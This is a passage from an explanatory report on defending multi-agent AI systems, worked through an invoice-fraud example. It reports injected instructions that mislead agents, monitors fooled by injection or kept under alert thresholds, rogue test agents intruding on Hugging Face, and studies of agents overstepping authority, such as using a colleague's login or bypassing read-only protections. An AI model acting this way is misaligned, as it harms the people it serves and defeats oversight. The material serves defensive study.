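AI analysts then read the posts and answered questions about the event. Across 14 models, analysts accepted the false claim an average of 74.4% of the time with proprietary models and 70.6% with open-weight ones. Individual models ranged from 42.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 91.5% for Claude 3 Haiku.

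Hu and colleagues then tried two safeguards: a majority vote among several analysts, and an AI judge that saw both the analysts' reports and the original posts. The false claims still got through more than 60% of the time. The analysts worked separately, but they all read the same selection of posts.

A criminal could try this on the invoice company with true reports that the supplier's bank is closing a branch, that the supplier has a new finance director, and that another customer has updated its records. None of these reports mentions a new account, but together they could make the request to change the supplier's account look routine, and a filter for false statements would not remove them.

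### The Byzantine bound

Research on distributed computing offers a guarantee against dishonest members, under strict conditions. A Byzantine fault is an arbitrary one, in which a member may stay silent, lie, or tell different members different things. According to the classical bound, *n* agents can tolerate *f* such faults only if

*n* ≥ 3*f* + 1

so seven agents tolerate two. The reason is easiest to see when messages can be delayed. An agent can't wait for more than *n* − *f* replies, because *f* faulty agents may never answer. But the missing replies may come from honest agents that are merely slow, so *f* of the replies it has could still be false. The honest replies, of which there are at least *n* − 2*f*, must outnumber those *f*, which requires *n* > 3*f*. With seven agents and two faults, an agent waits for five replies and at least three are honest. With six agents it waits for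 four, and two could be false.

*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) treats model errors as non-malicious and so requires only 2*f* + 1 agents. That number would also be enough with malicious agents if trusted software collected and counted the votes and all the honest agents voted correctly.

Language-model agents often don't meet the bound's conditions. It holds only for a fixed membership with a known limit on faults, but Chu notes that the number of compromised agents can grow as an attack spreads, and agents may also spawn new members. A limit of two faults is hard to justify when one hidden instruction could affect all seven agents at once, even though the bound doesn't require faults to be independent.

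The bound also guarantees only that honest agents agree, and they can agree on something false. Classical protocols usually assume that honest agents given the same inputs behave the same way. Two honest language-model agents may summarise the same invoice differently, so a difference between their summaries doesn't show that either agent is faulty.

Agents may fail to agree even when all of them are honest. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of small models to settle on one of the numbers their members started with. Only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. Warning the better of the two models that some agents might be malicious reduced its success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, although none were. Malicious agents, when added, mostly prevented agreement and rarely led the group to an invalid number. In a payment system, this would usually delay a payment rather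 than allow a theft.

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports that giving more weight to confident agents produced good results even with 85.7% of agents faulty, far beyond the classical limit. That limit still holds, because it covers faults of every kind. The method depends on faulty agents being less confident, and an attacker would try to make them appear confident.

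### Restoring independence

The easiest improvement is to hide the agents' answers from each other until all have voted. This preserved up to about two effective votes out of three in Batra and colleagues' test, and it stops agents from persuading each other during the vote. It can also be more accurate than debate. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), one model scored 66.7% on difficult questions when its copies corrected themselves in isolation and 60.7% when they debated. Hiding answers does not prevent errors that agents share because they run on the same model or read the same false document.

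Using different models helps with shared blind spots, but less than one might hope. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work. Two reviews by the same model found 42.7% of them, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. But two reviews by the different model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from that model's greater ability. Adding a weaker model can also make results worse if the agents debate. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best mixed group of small models scored 84.5%, while its strongest member scored 87.8% alone.

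Using different sources protects against false information that would mislead different models alike. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gave false passages to one or all of three debating agents. On one set of 382 questions, accuracy fell by 4 to 6 percentage points when one agent was misinformed and by 17 to 23 points when all three were. In one of Liu and colleagues' cases, two agents with clean documents prevailed over three with poisoned ones. The sources must have separate origins, however, so an email and a register entry copied from it count as one source.

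A deterministic check uses ordinary software to apply a fixed rule, so persuasive text can't change its result, and it doesn't share a model's blind spots. In Chenglin Yang's test, an LLM judge paired with fixed rules missed far fewer harmful actions than two LLM judges did. Such a check works only where someone can state the rule and the data is sound. For the invoice, that means comparing the account number with the signed supplier contract, not with the register. If the contract is out of date, the mismatch is a reason to ask a person, and more votes from agents that have read the same email would not settle it.

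## Monitoring activity across agents

Monitoring is meant to catch attacks that nobody wrote a rule against, whereas a check such as comparing an account number with a signed contract stops a fraud that somebody foresaw. Software records what all the agents do and raises an alert when something looks wrong. The alert can trigger an automatic safeguard or a review by a person. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that nobody yet understands their limits well.

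### What to record

To make an action traceable, software has to log every step of a task under one identifier and note which earlier steps each one used. For the invoice fraud, with 2207 as the task identifier, the log might look like this:

| Event | Who acted | What happened | Permission or approval | Earlier events used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intake agent | Tool call: opened an email from supplier 118 | Read the mailbox | None |
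| 2 | Intake agent | Message to the orchestrator: amount, order, "new bank details" ending 4471 | Contact the orchestrator | 1 |
| 3 | Orchestrator | Message to the records agent: update supplier 118 | Delegate register changes | 2 |
| 4 | Records agent | Memory write: account changed from 2093 to 4471 | Edit the register | 3 |
| 5 | Checking agent | Memory read: account ending 4471 | Read the register | 4 |
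| 6 | Checking agent | Message to the orchestrator: invoice matches | Contact the orchestrator | 2, 5 |
| 7 | Finance officer | Approved $48,000 to supplier 118 | Approval | 6 |
| 8 | Payment agent | Memory read: account ending 4471 | Read the register | 4 |
| 9 | Payment agent | Tool call: sent $48,000 to the account ending 4471 | Make payments; approval in event 7 | 7, 8 |

An investigator who starts from the transfer can follow the last column back through events 8, 4, 3 and 2 to the email. This works only if every message and tool call includes the identifier. If the agents handle hundreds of invoices at once and each agent numbers its own work, the investigator has to match their logs by time and guess which request led to which edit.

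Memory reads and writes matter as much as messages, because the records agent and the payment agent never contact each other in this fraud. Only the register entry connects event 4 to event 8. The false entry will also affect next month's invoice, which has a different identifier, so the last column must be able to point to events in other tasks.

The permissions column shows whether the records agent used a permission delegated for this invoice or its own standing permission. For an approval, the log should also include what the person had on screen. The finance officer's screen did not show where the account number came from.

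These links show what each agent received before it acted, but they don't prove what made it act. Yang and colleagues recommend testing a suspected path by replaying the task under controlled conditions or removing part of it. If the records agent repeatedly doesn't edit the register once the hidden text is removed, that text very likely caused the original edit.

Standard tools can collect much of this record. However, Paul Reid of the security company AttackIQ told IT Brew, for *Telling the difference between an attacker and an internal AI agent*, that many organisations still lack the means to follow data through their systems.

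### Why separate logs miss the attack

Each handover in the fraud looks proper, so each agent's own log would look proper too. The records agent's log, for example, would show only a request from the orchestrator and an edit the agent had permission to make. To find the fraud, an investigator has to trace the account number from one log to the next.

Few researchers have tested whether logs allow such tracing. Of the 44 security evaluations that Yang and colleagues examined, 20 recorded full traces, but only one of those, Agent-BOM, reported an explicit graph of which events depended on which.

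A local observer, which monitors a single agent, can still be useful because it can keep a detailed history. One on the records agent might hold years of register edits and raise an alert because supplier 118 has never changed its account before, but it has no access to the email. A system-wide observer receives events from every agent, so it can connect the email to the payment, though Yang and colleagues note that it may have to work from coarser logs.

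A system-wide monitor also gathers the company's most sensitive data in one place, and an attacker who controls it could hide evidence about every agent at once. The invoice company could reduce this exposure by keeping message text in the local monitors and sending the system-wide monitor only event links, trust labels and permissions. The system-wide monitor could still detect this fraud, because it would receive a chain of events that begins with an untrusted email and ends with a payment. Neither kind of monitor covers activity inside the supplier's systems.

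### Rules on permitted paths

The simplest detector checks the sender, recipient and tool for each event against a list of permitted combinations, and raises an alert or blocks the event if there is no match. In the invoice system, the intake agent may contact only the orchestrator, so a message it sent directly to the payment agent would raise an alert. Brian Golumbeck of the security company Optiv told IT Brew that companies should stop an agent that steps outside its scope, or ask for a decision on whether to permit the action. These rules run quickly, and *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) suggests running them before slower checks by a language model.

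However, every combination in the invoice fraud is on the list, so a rule has to cover a longer path to catch it. Maris's rules on the order of events can do this.

*SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) combines path rules with content checks. Its monitor starts with a graph whose points are agents and tools and whose lines are permitted interactions. As a task runs, the monitor adds the actual messages and tool calls, then compares the route with a library of known attack paths. A language model proposes risky routes based on each agent's tools and permissions, and security experts correct the list. Treating every unexpected route as an attack would cause too many false alarms.

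Checking for departures from the usual sequence of agents suits a system that always runs its agents in the same order. If an orchestrator chooses each next agent during the task, normal sequences vary from task to task, so an unusual one is weaker evidence of an attack.

He and colleagues tested the monitor on an email assistant with three agents, which sort incoming mail, summarise it and write replies. In one attack, a malicious email made the replying agent send false information in the user's name. Ordinary automatic replies take the same route, so the monitor couldn't detect the attack from the route alone. It also had to check the content of the messages and the reply's destination address.

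### Anomaly detection on the message graph

Another approach is to train a model to recognise compromised agents from their messages and connections. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, built a detector that runs after each round of conversation:

1. It converts what each agent has written, and the messages that pass between agents, into lists of numbers that represent their meaning.
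2. A graph neural network, a model designed for data about connected things, combines each agent's numbers with those of the agents that send it messages.
3. The network gives each agent a probability of being under attack.
4. In the next round, the system cuts off outgoing messages from the agents it has classed as risky, a simple form of quarantine.

The researchers trained the detector on labelled conversations. In tests, they made some agents spread wrong answers to quiz questions, planted false records in agents' memories, or attacked through tools. They defined attack success as the share of agents that behaved maliciously or incorrectly. In a group of 65 agents, this share reached 50.8% after three rounds without the detector and 11.5% with it. In a group of 80, the detector reduced it from 22.8% to 2.2%. The detector had been trained on groups of only eight, so it seems to work on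 much larger systems without retraining.

This measure includes ordinary mistakes, so even a good detector may not be able to bring it to zero. In one quiz test with GPT-4o-mini, 29% of agents were wrong in the opening round. After three rounds of conversation, 49% were wrong without the detector and 29% with it.

The results for tool attacks depended heavily on which model the agents used. The table gives attack success after three rounds for four ways of connecting the agents.

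| Connections | GPT-4o-mini, no detector | GPT-4o-mini, with detector | Claude 3.5 Haiku, no detector | Claude 3.5 Haiku, with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 36.5% | 3.0% | 20.8% | 29.2% |
| Tree | 47.5% | 4.2% | 25.9% | 29.3% |
| Star | 40.2% | 3.6% | 16.7% | 25.0% |
| Random | 26.2% | 3.3% | 17.5% | 24.2% |

With Claude 3.5 Haiku, the detector made things worse in every arrangement, possibly because its training conversations all came from GPT-4o-mini agents. If it misclassifies another model's messages, it may cut off uncompromised agents and leave compromised ones connected. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same detector reduced memory attacks on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Both models are old, and a company would have to repeat the test with its own models.

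Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their detector can't prevent the first compromise. It analyses messages that agents have already sent, so by the time it identifies an attacker, other agents may have acted on its messages. *SAIGuard* (2026) tries to intercept harmful messages before delivery by predicting how each message would change the system.

A detector trained on labelled attacks also depends on which attacks are in its training data. BlindGuard, a later system, learns without attack labels and looks for agents that differ from the rest. It may therefore detect new kinds of attack, but it can also flag a harmless agent with an unusual job. *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) compares BlindGuard and G-Safeguard on malicious messages that are harder to detect because they copy the format and style of ordinary ones and differ only in their intent and false information. The paper's own detector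 reads activations, the numbers inside the model as it runs. A company that rents its model over the internet usually cannot access them.

The invoice fraud would probably get past a detector like G-Safeguard because its messages look like routine office work and the only false detail is an account number. In *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Pan, Liu and colleagues criticise earlier graph detectors for relying on the general meaning of sentences and overlooking individual words. Changing the account number from 2093 to 4471 hardly affects that general meaning. They also find the detectors' results hard to interpret, which matters to an investigator deciding what to do about an agent with a risk score of 0.9.

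The graph can also represent access instead of messages. *Consensus–Bayesian Anomaly Detection in Agentic Access Graphs* models which people and agents use which directories, because one compromised agent can spread abnormal access faster than existing detection systems react. Such a graph might reveal an agent that suddenly reads hundreds of supplier records, even if its messages look ordinary.

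### A model that reads the record

A language model can read the log and report what looks wrong, including attacks that a fixed rule would miss. *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* gives the example of reworded injections.

In He and colleagues' monitor, one model checks prompts for attempts to override an agent's safety rules and checks responses for invented tool calls. Another tool, LlamaFirewall, looks for injections in the messages between agents. When a route matches a known attack path, the monitor rechecks the steps with a lower threshold for suspicion, then reports where the attack entered and how it spread. If the recheck finds nothing abnormal, a security officer decides whether the alert is real, so people receive the cases with the least evidence.

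The monitor detected both attacks on the email assistant. It also detected one on Magentic-One, Microsoft's general-purpose multi-agent system. In that attack, a request for a summary contained code that would send data out. These detections show that the method can work, but three attacks are too few to estimate how often it would miss an attack or raise a false alarm.

A model that reads the agents' messages also reads whatever an attacker has put in them, so an attacker could inject an instruction to report that all is well. He et al. assume that nobody compromises their monitor. A company can limit the damage by letting the model raise alerts but never clear those raised by a fixed rule.

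Timing is another weakness. The software from He and colleagues collects events through a queue, so the agents don't have to wait. This keeps the system fast, but an alert may arrive after a payment has gone through.

### Why most alerts are false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alerts when attacks are rare. Take a company whose agents perform 100,000 actions a day, of which 10 are malicious. A quick check flags 95% of malicious actions and 1% of harmless ones. Each day it raises

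10 × 0.95 = 9.5 true alerts

99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000 false alerts

so only 9.5 of about 1,009 alerts, or 0.9%, are real. At five minutes each, reviewing them all would take 84 hours of work a day.

More generally, if a share *p* of actions is malicious, and a detector flags a share *d* of malicious actions and *f* of harmless ones, the share of alerts that are real is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

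When *p* is tiny, *f* matters far more than *d*. Perfect detection would raise the share of real alerts from 0.94% to only 0.99%. To make half the alerts real at 95% detection, the company would need a false-positive rate of about one in 10,500.

A slower, more expensive check can examine only the actions the quick check flags. Suppose this thorough check confirms 90% of the malicious actions it receives and wrongly confirms 2% of the harmless ones.

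| Stage | Malicious actions | Harmless actions | Share that is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| All actions | 10 | 99,990 | 0.01% |
| The quick check flags | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| The thorough check confirms | 8.6 | 20 | 30% |

People now receive about 29 alerts a day, and nearly a third are real, but the system misses about one more malicious action a day. If the thorough check costs 10 cents per action, running it only on flagged actions costs about $100 a day, compared with $10,000 a day for running it on every action.

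The 2% figure has to hold for the harmless actions that the quick check wrongly flagged, which are likely to be the confusing ones. If the thorough check wrongly confirmed 20% of them, it would pass on 200 false alerts, and only 4% of all its alerts would be real. The two checks should therefore use different evidence. If the quick check is a model that evaluates an action's wording, the thorough one could trace the account number back to its source.

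Grouping alerts by task can help too. If the 100,000 actions belong to 5,000 tasks of 20 actions each, and false alerts occur independently, a harmless task has about a 0.1% chance of producing three or more alerts. Notifying a person only when a task reaches three alerts would produce about five false alarms a day. If all 10 malicious actions belonged to one task, the quick check would almost certainly flag at least three of them, so about one alarm in six would be real. In practice, though, false alerts tend to cluster, since an unusual but harmless task can set off several. An attacker who spread the 10 actions over 10 tasks would also usually stay below three alerts per task and avoid notice, unless the log linked events across tasks.

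The 95% detection rate may not last either, because the most capable models are becoming harder to monitor (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026).

### Detection at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, detected an intrusion in July 2026 by connecting weak signals. Forlini reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) that the intruders were AI models OpenAI had been testing. They were not part of a multi-agent system that Hugging Face ran, but Hugging Face had to pick out a few related events from a great many, which is similar to the task of monitoring such a system.

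Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company uses language models to separate real security signals from everyday noise. Correlating several of those signals revealed the intrusion. The disclosure doesn't include the number of false alerts, so it doesn't show how much review work this kind of triage saves.

Hugging Face then had AI agents analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. In hours, the agents reconstructed the timeline and separated real damage from decoys, which the company would normally have expected to take days. It had first tried leading commercial models, but their providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of attack commands. The company instead used GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines, and this also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving its systems. It advises others to have such a model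 ready before an incident.

The intrusion had continued over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal pages a staff member within minutes on any day of the week. OpenAI said that, in hindsight, some early signals from its agents should have triggered an earlier response, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weakness 2 months before hack* (2026).

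## Deciding which actions go to a person

An alert or an untrusted label is a reason to doubt an action, and sometimes only a person can settle the doubt, for example by phoning a supplier. But people can't check 100,000 actions a day, so a company has to choose which ones to escalate and when a person should step in.

### Approval, supervision and review

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies recommend human controls before, during and after an action.

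| Form of oversight | What the person does | Where it fits | Invoice example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval beforehand | Allows or refuses an action that is on hold | Costly actions that are hard to reverse | Paying $48,000 to a new account |
| Supervision | Watches the agents work and can stop them | Long tasks made of small, reversible steps | Matching a month of invoices with their orders |
| Review afterwards | Examines finished actions and reverses mistakes | Frequent, cheap actions that are easy to reverse | Filing invoices under cost categories |

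Supervision works only if the person has time to react, and the guidance warns that agents can outpace the people monitoring them. A company can create that time by delaying the agents' actions. If the payment software holds every transfer for an hour, anyone who notices a problem can cancel the transfer within that hour, and nobody has to approve each payment.

Stopping an agent halfway through a task can cause damage. If the agent marks an invoice as paid before it sends the money, an interruption between the two steps leaves the supplier unpaid and the accounts wrong. The stop control should therefore either complete linked steps like these or undo them.

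Whether an action is reversible can depend on what happens next. Staff can restore an old account number in the supplier register within seconds, but that doesn't bring back money the payment agent has already sent to a false one. Reviewing the edit afterwards may therefore be too late, so the company should either require approval for the edit or quarantine new account numbers until someone has reviewed them.

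### What should trigger escalation

A trigger is a condition that sends an action to a person. Seven are useful in the invoice system:

| Trigger | Example |
|---|---|
| The action is irreversible. | An agent asks to delete payment records. |
| The value is high. | A payment exceeds a set limit. |
| Untrusted data lies behind the action. | The account number came from an email. |
| Agents disagree. | One checking agent accepts an invoice and another rejects it. |
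| A monitor raises an anomaly alert. | Supplier 118 changes its account for the first time in years. |
| The request goes beyond the delegated scope. | The records agent asks to edit an entry it may only read. |
| The agent is uncertain. | The intake agent can't tell whether a scanned amount is $48,000 or $43,000. |

The easiest triggers to build depend on the type of action, because software can usually read that from the tool call. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) uses four types: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Participants supervised an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the day's goals. Spending, sending and deleting each included both actions that the goals required and actions that they didn't. A trigger based only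 on these types would therefore interrupt people for a lot of legitimate work. Adding a trust label reduces these interruptions by letting a small payment to a long-standing account go through, while a payment to an account number from an email waits for approval.

When an agent requests an action beyond its delegated scope, software should block the action first and only then let the agent ask for more authority. The person who answers must also hold that authority, or agents could use escalation to get around the permissions. For example, a clerk who isn't allowed to change bank accounts shouldn't be able to approve a change.

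### Why designers should set the triggers

The joint guidance advises system designers or operators to decide when an action needs human approval, rather than leaving this to the agent. An attack that changes what an agent does can also change whether it asks for approval. For example, the hidden text in the invoice might also include a claim that the finance officer has already approved the new account, leaving the agent no apparent reason to check. An approval trigger in the payment software still applies regardless of what the agent has read.

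Agents also exceed their authority without being attacked. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 286 tasks built from 44 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. The unauthorised action was technically possible, and a simulated user answered questions. Across 6,864 runs with four models, agents exceeded their authority 19.2% of the time. More reasoning effort made almost no difference. In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures than under malicious injections (23.5% against 17.6%).

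The agents consulted the user before finishing in 31.8% of runs. Claude Sonnet 5 did so most often (45.6%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash least often (8.3%). Across all four models, agents still exceeded their authority in 14.0% of the runs in which they asked, compared with 21.6% of the runs in which they didn't. Asking may not explain the difference, because the agents chose when to ask and may have asked more often when their limits were easier to see.

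Written instructions help with some models but not others. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one partway through, and had another model continue it in the user's role. In one scenario, the agent had to change a file that turned out to be read-only. When the project's instructions explicitly prohibited getting around this protection, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped doing so entirely, but Kimi K3 continued. In another scenario, the agent's own login failed and a colleague's was in a nearby file. The models used the colleague's login in 1 to 6 of every 100 sessions, so a company that runs thousands of sessions would see it regularly.

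Agents have become much better at noticing when they lack information. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) removed or obscured three to five necessary facts in each of 300 programming and database tasks. For example, a task might ask about "countries in the Middle East" without saying which countries to include. The agent could ask a simulated person, who answered only questions about the missing or obscured facts. With all the facts provided, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts. When it had to ask for the missing facts, it solved 39.3%.

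Claude Opus 4.6 is now well behind on the leaderboard for Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. It scores 38.33, compared with 77.33 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 79.67 for the leader, Muse Wonder 1.0. But the benchmark tests whether agents notice gaps and contradictions, and the fraudulent invoice has no obvious gap because it supplies an account number, though a false one.

### A cost rule for escalation

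Designers still have to decide where to set the limits. Suppose an action has a chance *p* of being wrong and would then cause a loss *L*. Without a review, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. A review costs *c* in staff time and delay, and the reviewer catches a wrong action with chance *d*. With a review, the expected cost is

*c* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*

This is lower than *p* × *L* when

*p* × *L* × *d* > *c*

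so the system should escalate an action when the loss that a reviewer would prevent, on average, exceeds the cost of the review.

If *p* = 0.02, *d* = 0.6 and *c* = $15, the left side for a $10,000 payment is 0.02 × $10,000 × 0.6 = $120. This is more than $15, so the payment goes to a person. For a $1,000 payment, the left side is $12, so the payment goes through without review. The two sides are equal for a payment of $1,250.

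The other triggers matter mostly because they change *p*. If the account number came from an unconfirmed email, the chance that the payment is wrong might be 20% instead of 2%. A $1,000 payment would then give $120, so it would go to a person too. Reversibility changes *L*, which should include only what the company can't get back. If the bank could recover 90% of a mistaken $10,000 transfer, *L* would be $1,000.

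The value of *d* depends on what the reviewer can see. In the invoice fraud, the finance officer's screen didn't show that the account number was new, so the chance of catching the fraud was close to zero. If *d* was 1%, reviewing the $48,000 payment would prevent an average loss of only $9.60, less than the $15 cost of the review. The company should improve the review. A phone call to the supplier that costs $40 and catches 90% of false accounts would prevent an average loss of $864.

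#### What the rule leaves out

Reviewers sometimes reject correct actions. If they reject 5% of correct payments, and each wrong rejection costs $200 in late fees and extra work, these errors add about $10 to the cost of each review. The limit then rises from $1,250 to about $2,070.

An attacker who knows the limit can stay below it. Nine payments of $1,200 would each pass without review, although they add up to $10,800. Software should therefore also apply the limit to the total paid to each account over, say, a month.

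The rule is based on average losses, so it is a poor guide to losses a company couldn't survive. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $5 million has an expected cost of only $5, but a small company might still want a person to check the action. Some harms, such as the exposure of medical records, also affect other people and have no obvious price.

An action can also be unauthorised without causing any loss. Zhang and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent only to suggest which emails she could delete. The agent deletes some itself, and these turn out to be promotions. Because *L* is near zero, the cost rule would never escalate the deletion, so limits on authority must apply separately from that rule.

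Finally, the rule treats each review in isolation, although a reviewer with a long queue may catch fewer errors.

#### Whether an agent can apply the rule

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, use a version of the rule in which the reviewer is always right (*d* = 1). An agent should then escalate when its chance of being correct is below

1 − *c* / *L*

If an error costs four times as much as a review, this threshold is 75%.

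One study tested eight models, most of them small and all now old, on decisions such as loan approvals. Each model was told how accurate a simple prediction rule was in similar cases. GPT-5-mini acted alone more often than not once that accuracy passed about 53%, whereas GPT-5-nano did so only above 91%. A company that switched models could therefore see a very different number of escalations without changing its rules. When the models had to judge their own accuracy, they overestimated it in 66% of the combinations of model and situation tested.

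DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju improved a small model's calculation by training it to compare the costs explicitly. When they told it the accuracy, it made almost every decision correctly, including on a type of decision absent from its training. Without that information, it was right about 84% of the time, so the hard part for an agent is estimating *p*.

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically for agents that hand difficult work to a stronger model. The avoidable loss depends on how well an agent's confidence matches its real chance of success, and the main danger is an agent that is confident and wrong. An agent's doubt is therefore a good reason to add a review, but its confidence shouldn't cancel a review that another trigger requires.

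### What a sound approval contains

The finance officer in the invoice fraud approved a payment to "supplier 118" without learning that its account number had just changed. A better request would look like this:

| Field | What the officer sees |
|---|---|
| Action | Pay $48,000 to supplier 118, account ending 4471, for invoice 2207 |
| Source of the account number | Email received on 1 December 2026; nobody has confirmed it with the supplier |
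| Recent change | The account ended in 2093 until today |
| Reason for escalation | High value; account number from an untrusted source |
| Approval valid until | 16:00 on 1 December 2026 |
| Number of uses | One |

Ordinary software should fill in these fields from the payment request and the log. An agent writing the summary could be manipulated into leaving out the change of account. The software that displays the request must also be outside the agents' control, or an agent could show the officer one account number and submit another.

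Vivek Vuppala argues in Biometric Update that an approval should cover only what the person saw, and that the record should state what that was. For example, payment software would compare the request with the record just before the transfer. If the invoice, amount or account differed, the person would have to approve the payment again.

Approvals should expire because the facts behind them can change. For example, the supplier might call after the approval to report that someone has broken into its mailbox. In Vuppala's example of a data access request, the system also checks before acting that the employee is still eligible and that the approver still has authority over the data.

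Each approval should work only once, even when a reply is lost. Suppose the bank accepts the payment, but its confirmation never arrives and the agent tries again. Vuppala's system responds to an identical retry by returning the original tracking number instead of creating a second request. A payment system needs the same protection, or a single approval could pay the invoice twice.

The approval also needs something an agent can't produce, because an agent with access to the officer's logged-in browser could click "approve" itself. Vuppala suggests that a signed-in session may be enough for routine requests, but riskier ones should require a passkey or a biometric check that confirms a live person is present. A passkey is a private key that signs a request after its owner confirms it, for example by touching a security device.

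TechRadar's *Why human-in-the-loop authorization is essential for securing AI agents* argues for passkeys kept on a separate hardware device. Attackers can get around phone prompts by deceiving the user or taking over the phone number, whereas a hardware key produces a signature tied to one approval request. A product manager at Yubico, which sells such keys, wrote the article, but its technical point is sound. The signature shows that someone with the device approved that exact request, but not that they read it.

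### Timeouts and second approvers

The system should not treat an unanswered request as approval. For an irreversible action such as a bank transfer, it should fail closed, so the money stays where it is, because a late fee usually costs much less than a stolen payment. The request can then go to a backup approver. The company should name this person in advance, because a manipulated agent that could choose the backup might pick whoever approves most readily.

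Waiting for a person to decide can be unsafe. If a monitor reports that an agent is copying the whole supplier register to an outside address, the system should cut off the connection immediately and then ask a person whether to restore it. Designers therefore have to choose a default for each type of action, based on which mistake would be easier to repair. They also have to plan for an attacker who sends a request late on a Friday, or floods the queue with harmless requests so that urgent ones expire unread.

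For the largest payments, a company can require two people to approve. Suppose each reviewer independently catches 60% of wrong payments. Together they catch

1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 84%

so the second reviewer adds 24 percentage points. With *p* = 0.02 and another $15 for the second review, this is worthwhile for payments above $3,125. But if both people rely on the same altered register entry, the second adds almost nothing against the invoice fraud. One of them should check the payment request while the other confirms the account with the supplier. A second approver also protects against a dishonest first one, provided that neither can approve on the other's behalf.

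The joint guidance suggests that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. If the agents share a model or a source, their approvals may add little to the person's.

### When agents belong to different organisations

Suppose the supplier has its own invoicing agent, which asks the company's orchestrator to change the account number. Someone at the supplier has to confirm that the new account belongs to the supplier, and someone at the company has to decide whether to send payments there. Neither can do this for the other, so the supplier's approval doesn't authorise a payment from the company's bank.

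The confirmation also has to come from a person through a channel that the request didn't provide. If the company's agent sends its question back to the supplier's agent, an attacker who controls the supplier's agent can answer yes.

The organisations should settle responsibility before anything goes wrong. The joint guidance describes a payment decision split into small parts among agents, from planning to execution, which makes it hard to establish afterwards which agent caused an error. It recommends clearly assigning responsibility for errors and defining legal accountability in policy. IMDA, Singapore's regulator for information and media technology, advises organisations to define responsibilities with external vendors as well as among their own staff. For the invoice system, a contract could state who answers escalations on each side, how quickly they must respond, and who bears the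 loss if they approve a false account or don't reply.

### Official guidance and law

The joint guidance from the six cyber agencies, published in May 2026, gives the most direct official advice on approvals, though it has no legal force of its own. Under it, operators should classify actions by their likelihood, potential impact and reversibility, and agents should not take high-impact actions without prior human approval. Actions that need a human checkpoint include system resets, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. Requests to delete logs should be held until a person approves them, because an attacker could use one to hide evidence. By default, agents should stop and escalate when a situation is uncertain.

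The EU's AI Act contains a legal requirement for human oversight, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people responsible must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
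- interpret that output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse it
- stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action, so supervision may be enough if it suits the risk. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. This requirement doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

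These requirements do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I. Systems in use before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The invoice system probably isn't high-risk under the Act, so the company would decide its approval rules.

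## How reliably people review agents' actions

People who supervise AI agents often catch far fewer wrong actions than the 60% assumed in the example for the escalation cost rule. Like a filter, a reviewer has two error rates: the share of harmful actions they approve and the share of legitimate ones they refuse. Both depend on what the reviewer can see, how rare harmful actions are and how many requests the reviewer has already handled.

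### How often people miss a harmful action

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user to approve each command before it runs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of this safeguard with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each tester's session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, in which a model checks commands in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

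Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had less to lose than developers working on their own code. Still, the testers and auto mode tended to miss the same commands. The testers refused six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, but would have refused about 16 if the two controls had erred independently. Adding the testers' reviews to the automated check would have raised the share of commands blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

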